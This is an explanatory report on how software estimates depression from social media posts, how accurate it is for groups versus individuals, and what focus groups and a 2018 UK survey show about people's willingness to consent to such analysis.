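# Public willingness to let social media posts be analysed for mental health monitoring

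## What does analysing posts for mental health involve?

Mental health analysis of social media posts uses software to estimate, from what people publish online, their mood or whether they have a condition such as depression. The estimate can be for one user or for a whole city or country. Researchers have worked on this since the early 2010s, mainly on depression and mainly with English-language text from Twitter (now X), Reddit and Facebook. They do this because many people with depression never get treatment, and because the surveys that health agencies rely on are infrequent and reach a few thousand people, while the platforms hold daily posts from millions.

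Hardly anyone writes posts to have them analysed for mental health monitoring, and a second, smaller body of research covers what users think of the practice. Their views depend on what they think the software does and how often they expect it to be right, so this section starts with how the analysis works.

### From posts to a score

Researchers start by collecting posts. They either obtain public posts in bulk, from the platform or from a company that resells the data, or ask volunteers for access to their accounts. For some of the people in the collection, they then need to establish who is depressed and who is not. Much of the later analysis depends on this step, called labelling.

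The best-known early study, *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, 2013), used a questionnaire to measure depression. The Microsoft Research team paid 1,583 American crowdworkers 90 cents each to fill in a standard 20-item depression scale, and invited those with a public Twitter account to share their username, which 637 agreed to do. After discarding careless answers and people whose illness had begun at the wrong time for the study's design, the team had 476 users and about 2.2 million tweets. Of those users, 171 scored above the cut-off for depression.

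Because asking people is slow, other researchers search for users who announce a diagnosis in posts such as "I was diagnosed with depression". *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024) describes how this method produced the field's large datasets, including one with 9,210 Reddit users who said they had been diagnosed with depression and 107,274 others. Nobody can verify these statements, and people who announce a diagnosis are unlikely to represent those who hide one or have never received one.

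The researchers then train a statistical model on the labelled examples to tell the two groups apart. The model relies mostly on people's words, especially expressions of negative emotion and frequent use of "I" and "me". The 2013 team also included how often someone replied to others, how many followers they had, and an "insomnia index" that compared posting at night with posting during the day. Models can also use images, voice and video, although Owen and colleagues thought in 2024 that these methods needed much more development before health services could consider them.

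Programs analyse the words in posts in different ways. The oldest method is to count the words that appear on a list. In *Using Social Media Data to Capture Emotions Before and During COVID-19*, Metzler, Pellert and Garcia (2022) give the example of a 25-word tweet that scores 4% for anxiety because one of its words, "anxiety", is on the anxiety list. Trained classifiers take word order and context into account, but it is hard to explain why they gave a particular answer. Large language models can be used without this training step. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, Gulino and Petrucci (2026) had one label posts for eight emotions linked to depression without giving it any examples. It scored 0.75 on a common accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, fairly close to the 0.80 scored by a model trained for the task. They then ran it on 469,692 Reddit comments.

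The last step is to score people whose mental state is unknown. The model gives each person a probability, and someone has to choose how high it must be to trigger an alert. eRisk, an annual contest for research teams, simulates this step. In the 2025 round, the organisers released the discussion threads of 102 depressed and 807 other Reddit users one at a time (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*). After each thread, a team's program could either wait or raise an alert on the user, and it could not withdraw an alert once raised. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes an entry that waits for three confident readings in a row before raising an alert. In most runs, its typical alert still came at the eighth thread of a possible 500.

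The contest's main scoring rule also reflects a judgement about whose interests count, because it penalises missing a depressed user about eight times as heavily as raising a false alarm. A health service might well choose that ratio, but a person wrongly flagged as depressed might choose a different one.

### What the score is for

The same software can serve quite different ends, and people may welcome one and object to the next.

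Population-level monitoring estimates how common a condition or mood is in a group, from many people's posts, without acting on any one person. It too goes back to 2013, when De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013), in *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, proposed a "social media depression index". For each day they counted the tweets that their classifier judged to indicate depression and expressed the count in standard deviations above or below its recent average. They did the same for ordinary tweets and subtracted the second figure from the first, so that a positive number meant a worse day than usual. Across US states the index had a correlation of 0.51 with depression rates from a government telephone survey. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures move in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relation.)

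Newer work is finer-grained. *Inferring Effects of Major Events through Discontinuity Forecasting of Population Anxiety* (2025) uses weekly anxiety estimates for US counties from about a billion tweets, with users weighted to resemble the communities they live in. Tweets are attractive because even the best survey of the pandemic, Gallup's panel, averaged fewer than nine answers per county per week, and a reliable figure takes about 50.

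Individual-level detection, which eRisk tests, labels a particular user as probably depressed, distressed or at risk. It is technically similar to monitoring, and the difference depends largely on whether the operator keeps a total or a list of names.

Emotion recognition, or emotion AI, is software that infers emotional states from text, images, voice, faces or behaviour. It does not have to assess illness, but it can easily be used to do so. Gulino and Petrucci's program, for example, labels emotions and then adds them up into a severity score for depression.

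An inference about a user's mental health can be used to decide what help or advertising they see. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (De Choudhury, 2025) describes the hope of bringing people suitable resources and timely support. The same inference could be used to choose advertisements for therapy apps, or for products people are more likely to buy when their mood is low.

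Direct intervention means that the person who posted receives human contact or a message because of what the analysis found. Owen and colleagues describe an early example that used no software. Around 2010, researchers read the Facebook profiles of first-year students, contacted those whose updates mentioned symptoms of depression, and offered them clinical screening. Organisations have since launched similar automated systems for the public.

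### Accuracy for groups

The strongest evidence for population-level monitoring comes from the United Kingdom. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 1.5 billion British tweets with two years of weekly surveys by the polling company YouGov. Each survey asked a representative sample of about 2,000 people how they had felt that week. The team recorded its hypotheses and methods in advance and set aside the period after October 2020, which had not yet happened, as a separate test. The figures below are correlations between the share of people reporting a feeling and the matching signal in tweets.

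| Feeling in the survey | How software read the tweets | To October 2020 | After October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Trained classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Trained classifier | 0.79 | 0.30 (could be zero) |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 (could be zero) |
| Happy | Trained classifier | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The two measures of sadness agree well in both periods. The measures of fear agree much better in the first, which includes the huge jump at the start of the pandemic, and a large shared shock makes any two measures of mood look alike. The word list for positive feeling failed, contrary to the team's prediction. For comparison, Garcia and colleagues point out that parallel weekly polls before the 2020 US election correlated at only 0.66 for Joe Biden's support and 0.53 for Donald Trump's.

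A shorter Austrian study found a closer match. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2021), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, collected 268,128 mood reports from readers of an online newspaper over 20 days. The daily share of good moods had a correlation of 0.93 with the tone of posts in the newspaper's forum and 0.63 with the tone of Austrian tweets. However, 20 days is a short period, and the survey respondents and forum users were readers of the same newspaper.

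Software often misreads single posts, but this method can still work because random mistakes cancel out. For example, the sadness list that Metzler and colleagues describe contains the word "miss", so a person about to miss a bus counts as sad. If roughly as many people write about buses every week, the error adds a constant and doesn't change the trend. Systematic mistakes can still skew the results. The 2013 index put depression among women at 1.5 times the rate among men, compared with 1.3 in surveys, and its creators suspected that the classifier had mistaken women's greater expressiveness for illness.

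Accepting analysis like the British study's would mean accepting guesses about individual authors, even when the result is a national figure. Men wrote 64% of the tweets whose author's gender the data supplier could infer, so the team averaged men's and women's signals separately. The analysis may also cover people who never posted. Tweets with sadness words were 75% more likely than others to refer to a third person, and Garcia and colleagues think Twitter may work as a measure partly because users report on the people around them.

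The study validated a measure of weekly mood. It did not measure how many people had depression, and its result may not hold in other places. Sametoglu, Pelt and colleagues (2024) reviewed 45 studies in *The value of social media language for the assessment of wellbeing* and found that most used English and relied on Twitter.

### Accuracy for individuals

Errors that cancel out across a large group do not cancel out for one person, and results for individuals are far weaker wherever researchers have checked them against something independent. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, recruited 1,006 Twitter users who filled in nine mental health questionnaires and let the team link the answers to their tweets. The team trained a model on part of the group and tested it on the rest. Its scores had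 a correlation of 0.16 with actual depression scores, which means it explained 2.5% of the differences between people. It was slightly better at predicting anxiety, which it had not been trained on. When the model had to give a yes-or-no answer, its accuracy was 57%.

The researchers then changed their definition of depression, counting anyone whose tweets contained depression-related keywords as depressed. When they trained the same kind of model using this definition, accuracy rose to 84%, but the model was identifying people who write about depression, not necessarily people who have it.

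This explains much of the optimism in the literature's figures. *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (2025) pools 36 studies and finds a correlation of 0.63, but 20 of the 36 relied on users' own declarations or did not explain how they knew who was depressed, and the result differed significantly depending on whether a study had used a proper measure. Where a study tried several algorithms on the same features, the reviewers used only the best one. De Choudhury, who led the 2013 work, reports that models trained on stand-ins such as declared diagnoses did well on their own tests but poorly on patients with a clinical diagnosis. The 2013 result of 70% accuracy also looks modest, because a program that called nobody depressed would have been correct for 64% of the users in that sample.

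Reece, Reagan and colleagues (2017) reported more favourable results in *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*. They had collected the depression histories of 204 people, and their models compared well with the average success of general practitioners, though the doctors had seen different patients. Language can also be more informative when people are answering questions about themselves. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, pooled studies that had an independent measure of depression and found an average accuracy of 80%, with the best results from structured clinical interviews. They left out studies that used only social media, partly because many of those derive the depression label from the text they then analyse.

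Current systems are better than those of 2013, but the old difficulty persists. In the 2026 eRisk test, on 523 Reddit users with long posting histories, the leading team was right in 80% of its alerts and, by implication, caught roughly 86% of the depressed users. In Chiu's own trials, the software gave nine users without depression a probability above 97% every time. They were writing with empathy about other people's depression, or about their own past episodes. Three depressed users never scored above 30%, however much of their writing it processed. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) describes a cruder version of the same fault in three language models adapted for mental health, which tended to label a tweet depressed if it contained depression keywords and not depressed if it lacked them. Grading severity is harder,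 and the best method in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025) chose the right one of four levels 58% of the time.

Developers cannot assume that a model accurate in one setting will be accurate in another. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) notes that models trained on one platform or population often do badly on others, so the researchers checked their own against human judgements of tweets before drawing conclusions about groups.

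### A thousand users

A program can be useful for describing a group but unreliable for identifying which members have a condition. Suppose it scores 1,000 users, of whom 170 have a common mental disorder, a term that covers depression and anxiety disorders. The program flags 80% of the users who have a disorder (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 80% of those who don't (its specificity).

The software flags 136 of the 170 users who have a disorder and misses 34. It also flags 166 of the 830 users who do not have one, and these are false positives. Of the 302 flags in total, 45% are correct. Although the software classifies four in five users correctly, a flagged user is more likely not to have a disorder than to have one, because people without a disorder are so much more numerous.

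The raw group figure is wrong too, since 30.2% of users have a flag and only 17% have a disorder. But an analyst can correct it. The flagged share is made up of true flags and false ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is (0.302 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.17. The analyst recovers the 17% exactly, still without knowing which of the 302 flags are the right ones.

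The 80% figures are illustrative, and higher than those in the Twitter study with independent questionnaires, where Kelley and colleagues' yes-or-no model had a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 63%. Applied to the same 1,000 users, that model would flag about 395, of whom about 88 (22%) would have a disorder. Since 17% of all the users have a disorder, a doctor would learn very little from a flag.

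The correction also works only if the analyst knows the error rates. If the analyst assumes a specificity of 80% and it is really 85%, the formula gives 10% instead of 17%. If it is really 75%, the formula gives 24%. With the weaker model, assuming a specificity of 63% when it is really 68% produces a rate below zero. Error rates also change as a platform's users and their habits change, so someone has to keep measuring them against surveys or clinical interviews, using people who have agreed to the comparison.

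### What counts as agreeing

A person can think this analysis is worthwhile without wanting their own posts included. Support in principle means approving of the practice in general, whether or not they would take part. Own-data consent means agreeing to have their own posts analysed. The person who gives or withholds that consent is a data subject. In this report, the term also covers anyone else whose data the software analyses or whom the result may affect, including a friend mentioned in a tweet.

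Implied consent means treating a public post, or acceptance of a site's terms, as permission for analysis, even though the person may never have considered the question. The two 2013 papers relied on both kinds of consent. The volunteers who supplied the training data had chosen to share their usernames. For the comparison between states alone, the depression index then scored about 132 million tweets by people nobody had asked. De Choudhury and colleagues defended this by saying that the tweets were public, that the team kept no information about real identities, and that their predictions concerned posts and not individuals. The last point is slightly at odds with the same paper's formula for a single user's daily index, which the team used to compare men with women.

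Studies can measure hypothetical willingness, which is what people say they would agree to when nothing is at stake, or observed consent, which is the share who agree when a researcher requests their data. In the 2013 survey, an early measure of observed consent, 637 of 1,583 respondents (40%) agreed. This figure probably understates willingness among Twitter users, since some of the others may have had no public account to share.

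## Do people accept tracking depression across a whole population?

The 2013 depression index used 132 million tweets from people who had no say in their use. Two years later, researchers asked Twitter users about such monitoring. *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring* (Mikal, Hurst and Conway, 2016) reports that most of the 26 participants accepted it, provided that the results were anonymous and described only groups. It remains the most direct study of the question, but because it is small, the reasons participants gave are more informative than the number who accepted monitoring.

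The team held five two-hour focus groups in the western United States in March and April 2015. The first two groups had five people each, none with a history of depression. The other three had 16 people in total, all of whom said a professional had diagnosed them with depression. Most participants had answered a flyer that the team posted on a city's Reddit page. About two-thirds were men, and the average age was 26.9, with the oldest aged 54. Some tweeted for work or to vent, and others mainly read other people's tweets. Months earlier, the charity Samaritans had suspended an app that scanned people's tweets for signs of suicidal thinking without notifying them or asking for their consent.

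Views ranged from enthusiasm through acceptance to opposition. Mikal and colleagues do not say how many people held each view, but when they asked about using tweets for public health monitoring, two participants replied, "I have no problem with that," and most agreed.

### Reasons for accepting it

Some participants thought the public benefit outweighed the loss of privacy. A 24-year-old woman with a history of depression liked the idea of tracking flu on Twitter because it would show where to send vaccines. A 26-year-old woman compared monitoring to fluoride in tap water, which people cannot avoid but does more good than harm. A 54-year-old man said he could not foresee every good or bad use of the data, and that privacy concerns should not prevent every use.

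These remarks were mostly about health monitoring in general. Flu is an easy case because it carries little shame and a health service knows how to act on a map of cases. People may not support tracking depression as readily, and the researchers describe support for it as qualified. A 42-year-old man with a history of depression, asked specifically about mental health, was content with monitoring as long as the data stayed anonymous and "completely, highly aggregated".

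The other main reason was implied consent. Participants in all five groups made some version of the argument that people who post publicly on Twitter have agreed to whatever others do with their posts. They reasoned that Twitter is free and public, and that anyone who dislikes this can make their account private, delete it or stop posting. Some limited the argument to Twitter, and one woman said she might feel differently about Facebook, where she expected some privacy.

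Some people who reasoned this way sounded more resigned than approving. One man's summary was "you are the product". Two people in separate groups compared social networks to the Wild West, and a man of 27 said that privacy no longer existed unless you created it yourself. People who assume that companies will take their data anyway have little reason to object to health researchers in particular, but they may not defend the researchers if something goes wrong. *Views on social media and its linkage to longitudinal data* (Di Cara, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) mentions care.data, a British health data programme that failed even though it was legal and technically feasible. It lacked a social licence, meaning public acceptance that goes beyond legality and that the public can withdraw.

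### What they thought they were agreeing to

Posting can imply consent only if people know what happens to their posts, and many participants did not. In 2015 anyone could collect tweets through a free interface or buy them from a reseller. Yet a 21-year-old woman who thought her account contained incriminating material relied on occasionally deleting things. A 20-year-old man was not very worried about his old tweets because Twitter would not let anyone scroll back that far. The limit he had in mind, about 3,200 tweets, applied to what the site displayed and did not mean that older tweets had been deleted.

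Others counted on being obscure. The man of 54 accepted that anyone could find his tweets, but "it's not like Beyoncé tweeting is the same as me tweeting". People are less likely to read his tweets than a celebrity's, but software can collect both just as easily, and obscure accounts are the useful ones for estimating depression in a population. Mikal and colleagues found that participants were often unaware of tools that can search tweets for particular words or patterns.

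Participants also did not think Twitter's terms properly informed users. One called them "a wall of text that no one ever reads". Participants wanted Twitter to tell people plainly, when they opened an account, that using the site meant letting others collect, analyse and sell their data. So the people who treated posting as consent also wanted clear notice, which by their own account Twitter did not give.

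The misunderstandings are unlikely to be spread evenly. Mikal and colleagues suggest that people with less experience of the internet are less likely to protect their accounts, so more of them would "agree" without knowing it and they would be overrepresented in the data. Citing earlier research on internet skills, they include women, some ethnic minorities and people whose parents had little education among these groups. *Contextual Consent* (2017) raises the same objection and adds people who share more than they meant to.

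### What "creepy" meant

Two people, in separate groups, called depression monitoring "creepy" even when it produced only aggregate results. One of them, a 21-year-old woman who otherwise supported using public posts for health research, said, "You're screaming into the void, and someone is listening."

When the researchers asked people to explain the word, participants started talking about individuals. The woman who had liked flu tracking imagined an algorithm telling her that she seemed to be feeling low, and thought the message would make her feel worse. Others feared that software would take their words out of context, or that people would learn of their illness and treat them differently. Mikal and colleagues conclude that participants had trouble separating aggregate from individual analysis, and that their discomfort was generally about individual analysis.

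That is a fair reading of most of the remarks, but it makes the participants sound more confused than they were. Even a figure for a group rests on guesses about individual users. *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (2024) bases its US county estimates on an average of about 500 tweets per user. Even if only county figures are published, people have to trust whoever holds the underlying data. The woman who spoke of the void also seems to have been uneasy about being listened to at all, and aggregation would not address that.

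### Doubts about accuracy

Participants who stayed reluctant about aggregate monitoring worried about unintended consequences and suspected that the figures would be wrong. They doubted that searching for words such as "sadness" would detect the forms depression actually takes. One man with a history of depression said that he stopped posting when he felt down, so "There'd be a huge gap there." A 40-year-old woman said she had never posted anything negative, although she had bad days. People also mentioned users who ran several accounts, and one participant asked why public health monitoring should work better than advertising, when advertisers could not even target their adverts properly.

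Others thought their depression would be easy to see. A man of 20 had tweeted during a bad spell in his last year of high school because he wanted his friends to know. Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2017), who reanalysed the same discussions in *Investigating Patient Attitudes Towards the use of Social Media Data*, add that he thought those tweets were probably a little exaggerated. A woman in the same groups said that her Facebook page showed only good news while her Twitter account was more candid, so how visible depression is might depend on the platform.

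Some of these problems matter more than others for a population estimate. Users who are always cheerful online, or who write about missing buses, add a steady error that doesn't affect the trend. Withdrawal is worse because people would post less when depression rises, so the estimate would rise by less than it should. British tweets still followed reported sadness well, but a sad week is different from an episode of depression, and people with depression may be the ones who post less.

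### When the result has a name on it

Participants disagreed about using the same software to identify particular users. Many worried about stigma. A man of 33 spoke of "the taint of depression" and said that relatives still asked whether he had taken his medication whenever he sounded cranky. Several others thought that finding people could get them help that their friends failed to offer. Mikal and colleagues illustrate this failure with an exchange in which a man of 29 admits unfollowing anyone who posts vague complaints about their life, and a woman wishes for an eye-roll button. The researchers point out that software does not unfollow people, but this is their own argument, and nobody in the exchange asks for software to help. Five discussions cannot establish how common each reaction is. Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) later used a survey to study this question in *Public Opinions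 on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*.

Most people in the three groups with a history of depression liked the idea of a psychiatrist using a patient's posts, with the patient's consent, to track their mood between appointments. Someone in the second group, which had no history of depression, had suggested this, and the researchers then put it to those three groups. One man said he was bad at reporting how he had been, especially to a doctor he had not seen before. Another wanted a graph of his mood swings because he did not know the answer when therapists asked how long he had felt a certain way. A third said he would be guarded with a new therapist in a way he never was on Twitter.

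Some people were sceptical here too. One woman posted mostly news and pictures of her cat and kept her feelings for a paper diary. Another said she gave her therapist the full, raw details but presented herself online as fine.

People responded more warmly to the proposal to let a psychiatrist see patients' tweets than to anonymous statistics, even though the psychiatrist would know whose tweets they were. The condition that results be aggregated may therefore reflect a wish to control who learns of their depression and what happens next. Patients who agree to let a psychiatrist look have that control, unlike strangers flagged by an algorithm.

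### The government's part

Participants disagreed about the role of government. Some wanted it to oversee the use of public data and protect users' rights. Others thought that oversight was unnecessary or that the platforms should provide it, and some feared that government oversight would lead to spying on people. The woman who had compared monitoring to fluoride would give researchers everything for free and make advertisers pay, but she said "the government should have absolutely no access".

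Distrust of the government complicates population-level monitoring, because public health agencies are its most obvious users. A public body usually needs to see the figures to send vaccines to the right place or open a clinic where depression is rising. The researchers do not report whether people who distrusted the government would have accepted it receiving only county averages.

### How much 26 volunteers can show

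Mikal and colleagues say their results do not generalise and present them as a source of hypotheses. Owen and colleagues call the study only indicative because its participants came from a narrow group. They were mostly young men who used Reddit, in a region the researchers describe as religious and conservative.

How participants were recruited may matter more than their age or sex. As *Contextual Consent* notes, studies of attitudes tend to attract people who are willing to take part in studies. Someone who dislikes researchers looking at their posts is unlikely to answer a flyer for a two-hour discussion about it. In a pilot, the team also tried recruiting from anonymous online mental health forums, but hardly anyone responded. The people who write most openly about their illness, and do so anonymously, might well have been the most worried about being monitored.

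The published table of participants lists age, sex and Twitter habits, but not ethnicity or sexual orientation. A 2024 survey on a different practice, *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity*, suggests that both could matter. Non-heterosexual respondents saw less benefit and more risk in schools monitoring teenagers' accounts than heterosexual respondents did, as did ethnic-minority respondents compared with white respondents. The survey found no significant difference between men and women, which is some reassurance about the excess of men in the 2015 groups.

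Despite these limits, the study shows that a person can accept monitoring because of a mistaken belief about what happens to tweets. A yes-or-no survey question would simply count that person as a supporter. The study cannot show what share of Twitter users would agree to monitoring.

### Later discussions

Later focus groups and interviews have asked related questions but have not repeated this one. Their participants also gave conditional support, and were less comfortable with implied consent.

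Di Cara and colleagues came closest to studying this subject. In September 2018 they met 14 members of Children of the Nineties, a study that has followed families around Bristol since the early 1990s. Participants saw examples of tracking disease symptoms and mood through social media, then drew cards describing who might collect what data and in what form. The younger group, in their late twenties, were happier when researchers reduced posts to what one participant called "numbers and data points". The parents were relaxed because they never posted anything they would not want the public to see.

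Their misunderstandings were the opposite of those in 2015. One parent feared that a program searching social media could also reach private emails. Once the researchers explained what it could and could not collect, everyone agreed to let the study's computers gather the text of their tweets. However, these people had been giving the study their health data for decades, and several said they agreed because they trusted it. Shiells, reporting on later work with the same families, also describes trust as crucial, along with a proper way for people to authorise or object to the use of their records.

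The Bristol groups raised a problem that the 2015 participants do not seem to have considered. Most people in the groups objected to having their friends' posts collected, even public ones, because the friends had not agreed. Some of the younger people eventually decided they would probably allow researchers to score the tone of friends' posts for important health research. Population-level monitoring collects everyone's public posts by default, including what they write about other people.

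Young people in Britain have been firmer about wanting to be asked. For *#BeSeen* (2024), researchers interviewed 27 people aged 16 to 24, some of them refugees or asylum seekers, about images of self-harm and the use of posts in research. Most were positive about research use but wanted to give consent first, even for public posts. Roughly a third, who had no history of self-harm, approved of using self-harm images. Another third, who had such a history, thought it an invasion of privacy, and the rest said it depended on the purpose. One young man said that people who post at a vulnerable moment would not want it broadcast "even if it is just as a statistic", but added that they had put it online. Images of self-harm are far more intimate than an ordinary tweet, so this does not directly contradict the 2015 groups. But *Exploring the Views of Young People*, a 2025 survey, found that young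 people regarded social media data as more personal than health records.

*Public views on research with publicly available data in Switzerland* (Daniore, Sedlakova and colleagues, 2025) is the largest and most carefully recruited of these studies. It reports on ten online focus groups held with 75 people in 2022 and 2023. A market research agency chose the participants to balance age and political views. Only 22% had heard of this kind of research before. They supported it if it served society and met proper standards, but they asked for extra precautions when the researchers described a project that predicted a person's health from social media posts. Some were happy with a right to opt out in general, but others wanted researchers to ask permission for sensitive subjects such as health. The team took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the paper gives the range of opinion but few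 of the participants' own words.

Two of the Swiss concerns relate to the condition the 2015 participants set. Many doubted that anonymisation would work, and said they did not understand it well enough to rely on it. They also feared that pharmaceutical or insurance companies would profit at the public's expense from conclusions about a population's health. Anonymisation would not prevent this, because an insurer could raise prices in a district with a high depression rate without knowing residents' names.

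## How many support finding depressed users, and how many would allow it for their own posts?

In a 2018 UK survey by Ford and colleagues, 60% of respondents supported software that looks for depressed Facebook users, and 44% would let it analyse their own posts. Fewer than 200 people took part, so these figures depend heavily on who they were, as well as on the exact wording of the questions.

### Who answered

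The questionnaire was online from 1 February to 24 October 2018 and open to any UK social media user aged 16 or over. The team advertised it on the websites and social media pages of mental health charities such as Mind and Samaritans. They also paid for adverts on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and used university mailing lists and groups interested in health data. 183 people completed it. Their average age was 38, 69% were women, and 85% were white, close to the share in England and Wales.

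Of the 183 respondents, 114 (62.3%) said they had had depressive symptoms long or severe enough to make them think about seeking help. That is a looser test than a professional diagnosis, but Ford and colleagues still regard the share as well above average and attribute it to the charities. They wanted to include these people because they are the ones who would see the adverts.

Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. Recruitment could have skewed the answers in either direction, because people on a health data mailing list probably support data research more than most people do, while people who have lived with depression may have more reason to fear exposure. The published results do not break down answers by recruitment method.

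The survey's timing also makes its results harder to interpret. In March 2018, the survey's second month, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Some respondents mentioned this, and one wrote that, after recent revelations about Facebook's ethics, it would be "extremely disturbing" if the company used their data for health screening. Ford and colleagues do not compare answers from before and after the news, so the size of its effect is unknown.

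Later reports did not always reflect these limits. The Psychologist's *Survey finds that the public wouldn’t trust companies to scan social media* (2020) mentions the charities and the scandal, but presents the results as the view of the public.

### Three answers

The researchers described a use that many people would consider benign. Charities that offer help with depression struggle to reach those who need it, and Facebook already lets advertisers choose who sees their adverts. Software could estimate from users' posts who was depressed, so that a charity could show its adverts to those people. This is individual-level detection, although nobody would phone or visit the users the software identified.

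In the main question, respondents read that software might be able to work out from Facebook content whether a user was depressed or in a low mood, in order to offer information about services. They could then accept or reject three statements, which applied "if this technique is shown to work well".

| Statement | Said yes | Answered | Share | Range if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
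| I support the idea in general | 96 | 160 | 60.0% | 52–68% |
| I would consent to analysis of my own Facebook content | 69 | 157 | 43.9% | 36–52% |
| I would be comfortable with analysis of my content without my explicit consent | 24 | 157 | 15.3% | 10–21% |

Respondents were judging a tool that works well, but the study that tested a model against questionnaires found that most of the users it flagged would not have a disorder. Someone who would approve of accurate software but reject software that is usually wrong still had to say yes. The questionnaire did not define "work well", so respondents may also have had different standards in mind.

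The statements had no "not sure" option, so undecided people had to choose a side or skip the question. Of the 183 respondents, 23 skipped the first statement and 26 skipped the other two. Respondents had also just rated a list of statements about the software, five of which described harms or unease and two of which described benefits. That may have made some of them warier.

### How firm the percentages are

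The last column of the table shows how far each figure could be from the truth through chance alone. For a random sample, the range is roughly

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / number of answers)

For consent to analysis of one's own posts, the 95% confidence interval is 0.439 ± 1.96 × √(0.439 × 0.561 / 157), or 44% plus or minus 8 percentage points. The 183 participants were volunteers, not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated ranges, by an amount that can't be determined.

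Even on this generous reading, the claim that most people would refuse is not firmly established. Ford and colleagues are right that most of those who answered would not consent (88 of 157, or 56%). But the range for consent runs up to 52%, so a population in which slightly more than half would agree could easily produce this result. Another 26 people skipped the statement. If all of them would have consented, the share consenting would be 52% (95 of 183), and if none would have, it would be 38%. Both extremes are unlikely, but even among the people who took part, it isn't certain that most would refuse.

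The figure for support in principle is a little firmer, because its whole range lies above half. The low figure for analysis without explicit consent is the firmest of the three. Even if all 26 people who skipped that statement had been comfortable with it, the share comfortable would be only 27%.

### Supporters who would not take part

The gap between the first two answers is more certain than whether either exceeds 50%, because the same people gave both answers. Ford and colleagues do not report how many supporters would refuse to have their own posts analysed, but the totals set a minimum.

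At least 24 of the 96 people who supported the software, or a quarter, said no to analysis of their own posts. This assumes that the 157 people who answered the consent statement were all among the 160 who answered the first statement. At most three supporters then did not answer the consent statement, so at least 93 said yes or no to it, and only 69 people in total said yes. The true number is probably higher than 24, because a few of those 69 may have disliked the idea in general but been willing to take part.

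The gap is probably not due to chance. The standard test for paired answers compares how many people switched from yes to no with how many switched from no to yes. For a difference of 24 to be compatible with chance, about 150 of the 157 people would have had to answer the two statements differently. Almost everyone willing to have their own posts analysed would then have opposed the software, which is implausible. These totals don't show why someone might support the practice but decline it for their own posts.

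The same arithmetic works for the second and third answers. Of the 69 people who would give explicit consent, at most 24 were comfortable without it. So at least 45 of the 69 (65%) would say yes if asked but were not comfortable with not being asked.

Implied consent had much less support here than in the 2015 focus groups, but those groups were discussing public tweets. When Ford and colleagues asked who could see different kinds of Facebook post, 75% said they shared descriptions of their state of mind with friends only, and 11.5% said they posted them publicly. People who limit a post to their friends have little reason to think they have given strangers permission to analyse it.

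### Benefits and harms

Respondents also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. These are the average ratings for the statements about analysing Facebook content for depression.

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| I would be worried about my privacy | 3.91 |
| I would find it intrusive | 3.80 |
| People might end up "outed" as having depression | 3.73 |
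| It would make me feel uneasy | 3.69 |
| It could identify people who struggle to seek help | 3.58 |
| It would increase access to mental health services | 3.34 |
| It would increase stigma | 3.10 |
| The benefit to individuals outweighs the risk to my privacy | 2.80 |
| The benefit to society outweighs the risk to my privacy | 2.73 |

On average, the group agreed that the software could find people who do not ask for help. They agreed most strongly with concerns about privacy and intrusion, and only slightly with concerns about stigma, which had been a prominent fear in the focus groups. When they had to weigh the benefits against the concerns, they leaned against the software.

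The average answers to both statements were just below neutral. With about 160 answers, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 2.9 for society's benefit and from 2.6 to 3.0 for individuals. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was about 1.25 for both statements. It would have been 1.41 if people had divided themselves equally among all five answers, so many people must have agreed and many disagreed. In a commentary for the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, the psychiatrists Charlotte Cliffe and Rina Dutta describe the near-neutral averages as ambivalence. The group was certainly split, but its individual members may not have been ambivalent.

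Respondents' scores show that they did not believe the benefits outweighed the risks to privacy. This matches the conclusion in the paper's abstract, but another sentence in the abstract reverses the finding, stating that respondents "did not believe that the risks to privacy outweighed these benefits". The preprint by Ford and colleagues contains the same error. Cliffe and Dutta report the finding correctly.

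Respondents were uncomfortable with every version of the analysis that the team asked about. They rated their comfort at 2.66 if they knew about the analysis, so the clear notice that the 2015 participants wanted would not have been enough for many of them. Comfort was 2.68 with analysis by a computer algorithm and 2.25 with analysis by a human. Adverts from mental health charities scored 2.79, only a little better than the 2.44 for those from brands and businesses.

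The preference for a computer fits what people said about exposure, since no person would read their posts and gossip about them. But a service that wants to catch false positives would probably have a person check the software's flags, the arrangement these respondents liked least.

### Would the posts show it?

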